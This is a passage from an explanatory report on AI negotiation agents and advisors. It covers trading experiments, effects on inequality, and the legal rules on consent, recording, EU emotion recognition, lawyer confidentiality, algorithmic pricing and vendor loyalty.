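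Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how model strength affects trades of real possessions. Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two of these, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12.

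Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They were ranking whole bundles of goods, and getting the right item may have mattered more to them than saving a few dollars. A user who overpays slightly on every purchase could stay satisfied and never switch to a better agent.

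A strong model also needs good information about its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents chatted with employees for five minutes before trading books for them. When the agents compared two books, they agreed with their user's ranking 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people's tastes, rather than because they traded badly.

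In all of these experiments, the agents made the offers themselves. The results show that a stronger model can get better terms when everything else is the same, but they do not show how much of that advantage remains when a person decides what to send. People may weaken good suggestions, as some players with an advisor did in the chip-trading game. They may also catch serious errors, such as a purchase $400 over budget. A direct test would randomly assign each of two human negotiators a strong or a weak advisor and compare the deals across all four combinations.

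### Does cheap support help the weaker side?

AI support may well reduce inequality even if some people have better models. Experienced negotiators already know how to research a salary and respond to a low offer, and wealthy people can pay a lawyer or an agent. A person with neither advantage has the most to gain from free advice. That advice could be good, since *PieArena* (2026) found that leading AI agents negotiate as well as MBA students on business-school cases.

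The Yale tournament somewhat supports this argument. Against an o3 seller, a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6% of the gain, while a buyer using o3 kept 32.3%. If the seller would accept no less than $100 and the buyer would pay no more than $200, using o3 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash would cut the price from about $188 to $168. But this compares two AI buyers, and a beginner without software might do better or worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

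In one trial, buyers who received feedback from the ACE coach later paid about 4% less for a sublease, but in another, a handbook made people about as willing to negotiate as an AI coach did. These averages don't show whether the least experienced people gained most. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's skill beforehand, randomly give some of them support, and compare the gains of beginners and experts. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for negotiation support.

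Even if beginners gain most when only they have AI support, the benefit may shrink once their opponents have it too. A tenant might use a free chatbot to bargain over rent while the landlord uses a better model and records of a thousand past leases. If they are negotiating only over price, any gain for the landlord is an equal loss for the tenant.

Negotiations with several issues leave more room for both sides to benefit, but advice cannot replace a good alternative. Suppose the job candidate has no second offer and is about to accept $90k, two remote days and a June start, which is worth 0.25 to the candidate and 0.95 to the employer. Software could suggest asking for two more remote days, which would raise the deal's value to the candidate by 0.25 and lower its value to the employer by only 0.05. Many employers would agree to that. Getting a higher salary would be much harder, because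 the employer has another applicant and the candidate has no other offer. Help with finding a second job offer might be worth more than any advice about what to say.

Cheap support can even create a pay gap between two groups while raising pay for both. Suppose the groups in the pay example are men and women, and that without advice a man and a woman would both accept the employer's opening offer of $90,000. With the software, he asks for $110,000 and gets $100,000, while she asks for $103,400 and gets $96,700. Both earn more than before, but she earns $3,300 less than he does.

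## Consent, confidentiality and legal rules

Software that helps one person negotiate also collects information about the other. Suppose a job candidate discusses terms with an employer on a video call while an AI notetaker is running. The notetaker's vendor transcribes both voices, sends the text to a language model that another company may operate, and shows the candidate a list of agreed terms and an estimate of the employer's priorities. The vendor may keep the transcript and use it to train its next model. If the two sides go to court, the employer's lawyers can request the transcript.

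The candidate accepted the vendor's terms when opening an account, but the employer never agreed to them. Justin Brewer was in the employer's position in February 2025, when he joined a Zoom meeting that another participant was transcribing with Otter.ai. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports his claim that he did not know the company would store and use what he said. Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* reports Otter's reply that only users start recordings and that its terms make them responsible for getting permission.

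### Why the other side's consent matters

Nobody needs permission to take notes in a negotiation or guess at the other side's limits, but software also gives an outside vendor an exact copy of the conversation, which it can reuse. If a hundred candidates record their negotiations with the same employer, the vendor can tell the next candidate how much that employer will usually concede. The transcript may also describe people who were not on the call, such as another applicant for the job.

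Consent to a recording is also narrower than consent to analysis. An employer who hears "I'm using a notetaker" probably expects a summary, not an estimate of the lowest offer it would accept. But users have a reason to say as little as possible about the tool, because players labelled as AI got worse deals in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, and an employer who knows that software is analysing the conversation may reveal less. Disclosure rules therefore matter most when users would prefer not to disclose.

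### Recording law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act allows a recording if one participant consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The California Invasion of Privacy Act also prohibits outsiders from listening in. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation, so a company that unlawfully analysed 1,000 calls could owe $5 million.

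A participant can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, so many cases depend on whether the software vendor counts as an outsider. The law firm ZwillGen describes two tests that courts have used. The extension test treats a vendor that only supplies a tool as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder. The capability test treats the vendor as an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes.

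*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) concerned software that gave call-centre staff live transcripts and suggested replies, which makes it similar to a negotiation advisor. Google argued that it did not train its models on the calls unless the business using the software agreed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court let the case continue because Google was capable of training on the calls. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes an early ruling, decided on the same test, about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders.

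Holland & Knight (2026) report a ruling about the call-analysis company Invoca that is even more relevant to these tools. The court found that a third party's undisclosed phrase-spotting, AI conversation analysis and sentiment detection were sufficient grounds for an eavesdropping claim.

| Case | Software | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google*, February 2025 | Call transcripts and suggested replies | California claim may continue |
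| *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, August 2025 | AI telephone ordering | California claims may continue |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, January 2026 | Telephone platform | Federal claim dismissed |
| Invoca case, reported May 2026 | Conversation and sentiment analysis | California claim may continue |
| *Guerra v. Papa John's*, June 2026 | Call centre | In favour of the companies |
| Otter.ai case, August 2026 | Meeting transcription | Some claims may continue, others dismissed |

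The rulings that let claims continue do not establish that anyone broke the law, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. In the Otter.ai case, Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that claims about real-time interception, third-party eavesdropping and voice data can continue. The judge dismissed a claim about unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026) notes that the case is still at an early stage.

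Companies have also won some important cases. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for lawyers on the companies' side, describes the Papa John's ruling as a fundamental shift in how call centres can defend themselves. Plaintiffs in federal court also have to show actual harm. Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, contrasts *Ambriz* with a later appeals ruling, *Popa v. Microsoft*, which found that routine website tracking did not meet that standard. A buyer could more easily show harm if software revealed their limit and they paid a higher price as a result, but they would have to prove that this raised the price.

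It is less certain how these laws apply to typed chat. In a case about the chat feature on Converse's website, the appeals judges asked whether California's wiretapping law covers internet communications at all, then ruled for Converse on the evidence, according to National Law Review's *No Wire, No Violation*. Recording law probably does not cover a candidate who pastes an old email from the employer into a chatbot, because nobody records a call or intercepts a message in transit, even though the email may give the chatbot as much information as a call would.

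Software vendors can reduce their risk under the capability test by making themselves technically and contractually unable to reuse the conversation. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, about a suit against another notetaking company, advises businesses to check their default settings for training data, how they notify people during meetings and whether non-users have consented.

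### Emotion recognition in the European Union

The EU AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as voice, face or typing rhythm. The ban also protects job candidates, because "workplace" includes recruitment.

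| What the software does | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| An employer's tool infers a candidate's nervousness from their voice | Banned |
| A company's tool infers its salespeople's emotions to assess them | Banned |
| The same tool, used only for their training and with no effect on their jobs | Allowed, but high-risk |
| A seller's tool infers a customer's anger from their voice | Allowed, but high-risk |
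| A tool infers anger from the wording of messages | Outside these rules |

A single sales call can fall under two of these rows, because a tool may analyse the customer's voice but in most cases may not analyse the salesperson's. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) uses sentiment analysis of sales calls as its first case study. A vendor would have to separate the two voices reliably or analyse the salesperson's voice only for training.

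The legal line between voice and text doesn't match how much each can reveal. An employer may use a language model to look for desperation in a candidate's emails without breaching the emotion ban, yet the emotion scores that Rakshit and colleagues linked to satisfaction in disputes came from text alone. One of the Act's concerns about emotion recognition is that people express emotions differently across cultures, which Hale and colleagues also found in written disputes.

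The definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring *intentions* from biometric data. A tool that predicts from a buyer's voice whether the buyer intends to walk away might therefore qualify even if it never identifies an emotion, though the guidelines do not cover that case.

High-risk systems are legal but will have to meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the categories relevant here. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore release a voice-analysis tool in November 2027 and avoid the requirements as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

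The duty to inform people was not postponed. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency of AI-generated content*, businesses that expose people to emotion recognition have had to tell them so since 2 August 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that this notice doesn't make a banned use legal. Since the same date, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This requirement covers an AI delegate that bargains with the employer, but apparently not an AI advisor whose suggestions the candidate reads and rewrites.

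The General Data Protection Regulation partly fills the gap for text, since it applies to typed messages as well as speech. A company that analyses either needs a legal basis, such as consent, and generally has to explain what it does with personal data. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, which may include a candidate's own job negotiations, but it doesn't exempt the vendor.

### Dispute resolution and hiring

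The AI Act also treats some software for settling disputes outside court as high-risk. The category covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law, and systems used in a similar way in arbitration, mediation and other alternatives to court. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the part on alternatives to court as covering only software that assists the body handling the dispute, and only when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

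The draft therefore covers software that helps an arbitrator write a binding decision, but not a tool that predicts a settlement for one party or its lawyer, because neither acts for the arbitrator. It also leaves out procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. This would probably exclude a mediator like Yang and Nyarko's, because either side can refuse its proposals.

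This last distinction is not clear-cut, because a voluntary agreement usually becomes a binding contract once both sides sign it. The draft acknowledges that parties can also have a court make a mediated agreement enforceable, and says that legal effects depend on national law and need checking case by case. A mediation service may not know in advance whether its users will seek court enforcement.

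The guidelines are not final. Ciarb, a professional body for arbitrators and mediators, expects the Commission to adopt them at the end of 2026 (*We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI*, 2026). The SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and other institutions asked the Commission in a joint letter to clarify that the high-risk label applies to systems used in deciding a case, not to the institutions' administrative software.

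Amendments made in 2025 to an EU directive add a safeguard for consumer disputes. The parties must be told when automation, including a simple rule-based program, plays a part in the decision, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. These rights take effect through national law, and they don't apply when two people bargain without a dispute-resolution body.

For the job example, the Act's employment category may matter more. It includes software for recruiting or selecting people and for making decisions that affect the terms of their work. An employer's tool that estimates the lowest offer each candidate would accept could fall into this category, while a candidate's own advisor would not. Having a manager approve each offer wouldn't change that, because the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use falls into a high-risk category. The guidelines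 allow exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people, and estimating a candidate's priorities probably counts as profiling.

### Personalised prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, deals with software that estimates what a customer will pay. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price generally must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

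Suppose a shop's chatbot infers that a buyer would pay $190 for an item and automatically quotes $180, when a single price for everyone would have been $150. The shop would have to show the notice but could still charge $180. The buyer would learn that personal data affected the price, but not that the estimate was $190 or that other customers paid less. The notice would mainly help buyers who then check another shop.

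The law is harder to apply to haggling. If a salesperson sees the estimate of $190 and decides to ask for $180, it is debatable whether an algorithm set the price. The law covers only goods and services for personal or household use, so it leaves out salaries and contracts between businesses. It also does not apply to buyers who use software to estimate a seller's limit.

### Lawyers and their clients

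A lawyer who uses negotiation software has stricter duties than a candidate using it alone. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most states have adopted in some form, bars lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, with certain exceptions. This information includes the lowest settlement the client would accept. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure.

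In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied its confidentiality rule to generative AI. Lawyers need informed consent before they enter a client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, because the tool could later reveal it to someone else. To get that consent, the lawyer has to explain the risk to the client, and a standard sentence in their contract is not enough.

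Rule 1.6 also covers what the opposing party said, as long as it relates to the case. But the rule protects the lawyer's own client, who can agree to share those remarks. An employer whose remarks end up in the software of the candidate's lawyer can't rely on the rule for protection.

Clients who consult a chatbot on their own have much less protection, and attorneys told Law360 that the practice is now ubiquitous. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that documents a defendant had produced with Claude on his own initiative were not privileged, so he could not withhold them from the prosecution. One reason was that the service's terms gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Someone who types "I would settle for $40,000" into a consumer chatbot may later have to disclose that message to the other side.

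Transcripts create the same risk. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warns that it is unclear how courts will treat AI notes when parties must hand over evidence. It says the safest approach is to announce the notetaker and get everyone's explicit consent.

### One vendor advising competitors

A vendor that serves many employers can learn things from each that they would never tell one another. Suppose two employers want the same engineer, and one would pay up to $115k and the other up to $110k. If they bid against each other, the salary rises to about $110k, where the second employer drops out. But if both follow software that has both their limits and recommends stopping at $95k, the engineer earns about $15k less, and the employers never have to communicate.

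US competition law traditionally requires an agreement between competitors, which is hard to prove if they each simply bought the same product. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, tested this requirement. In the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. It may still train its models on such data that is at least 12 months old.

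California has gone further by specifically covering "common pricing algorithms" in its competition law since January 2026. These are tools used by two or more people that rely on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. It is illegal to use one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommendations. The definition of price includes pay, so the software in the engineer's case could qualify. The law does not cover a tool that uses only its own customer's records.

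These rules concern competitors, so they don't directly help when one vendor advises both the employer and the candidate in the same negotiation. Even if neither user can see the other's data, the vendor has data on both sides' negotiating limits. The candidate's protection then depends on what the vendor has promised and whether it owes the candidate a duty of loyalty.

### Should the software owe its users loyalty?

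Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, people who have to act in the interest of those who trust them. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as information fiduciaries, with similar duties toward the people whose data they collect. The companies could still earn money from their users, but not by using their confidences against them.

Yang and Nyarko summarise the main objection to treating companies as fiduciaries for their users, which Lina Khan and David Pozen published in 2019. Khan and Pozen argue that a for-profit company also has duties to its shareholders, and that the two loyalties conflict. They also worry that the fiduciary label would achieve little except to delay stronger regulation, such as limits on the business models that cause the conflict. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciaries routinely serve several principals, and that Khan and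 Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. For example, an investment firm's managers may pursue profit for its shareholders, but the firm must still be loyal to the clients whose money it manages.

A candidate might pay for an AI advisor whose vendor also gets a fee from employers whenever a candidate accepts an offer. The vendor earns more if the software recommends accepting $90k now than if it recommends holding out for $100k. A duty of loyalty would prohibit recommending the lower offer for the sake of the fee, and Tuch seems right that serving its shareholders would not excuse the vendor. But the candidate would rarely discover a breach, because disloyal advice looks like cautious advice. A ban on the fee would be easier to enforce, which supports Khan and Pozen's preference for changing the business model.

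Loyalty to the candidate wouldn't protect the employer either. The employer shared nothing with the software in confidence, and an advisor loyal to the candidate should use anything the employer accidentally revealed.

A mediator that serves both sides has a harder task. The duty stops it from using the employer's reservation value to propose a deal the employer would barely accept. But the duty doesn't determine whether to propose the deal worth 0.7 to the candidate and 0.6 to the employer or the one worth 0.5 to the candidate and 0.9 to the employer, since both are efficient and each favours a different side.

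Yang and Nyarko's mediator mostly avoided this problem by not changing the agreed price and by letting either side refuse. They argue that Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker in their setting, where the intermediary serves two individuals in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. That is true of the experiment, but a commercial mediator would need income. If an employer pays for the service and uses it for a hundred hires a year, the vendor has a strong reason to please the employer and little reason to please a candidate it will never see again. Splitting the fee between them would help only partly, because the employer would still be the repeat customer.

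### Which safeguards are compulsory

Balkin's duties remain a proposal for most negotiation software, and the existing rules require other safeguards only in particular settings.

| Safeguard | Where rules require it | Where it is mostly voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the other side | Recording confidential calls in all-party states; EU emotion recognition; AI that talks directly to people in the EU | A private advisor that reads typed messages |
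| Keeping each side's data separate | Lawyers' duty of confidentiality; partly, competition law for rival firms | A vendor that advises both sides of one deal |
| Stating uncertainty | Accuracy information for EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Showing a range with each forecast |
| Human review | EU consumer disputes, on request; oversight of EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Advice to someone negotiating alone |
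| Records | Logs for EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Nearly everything else |

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice considers that concerns about technology in mediation apply fully to negotiation, but its guidance is not legally binding.

Even where a rule applies, it may require less than a negotiator needs. A vendor can document that its forecasts are right 80% of the time without showing that a particular 70% forecast is unreliable because the talks have barely begun. A human reviewer who sees only the final recommendation can't tell that it depends on the software having missed an agreement about the start date. To review it properly, the reviewer also needs the transcript, the software's record of terms and the estimates it showed at each turn.

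Keeping those records conflicts with confidentiality, because a full log contains both sides' words and perhaps the user's limit, and a court may order its disclosure. One compromise is to store the limit separately, keep the rest for a fixed period that both sides know about, and then delete it unless someone has challenged the deal. The period should be long enough for problems to surface, since a candidate might learn only months later that colleagues with the same job got $10,000 more.
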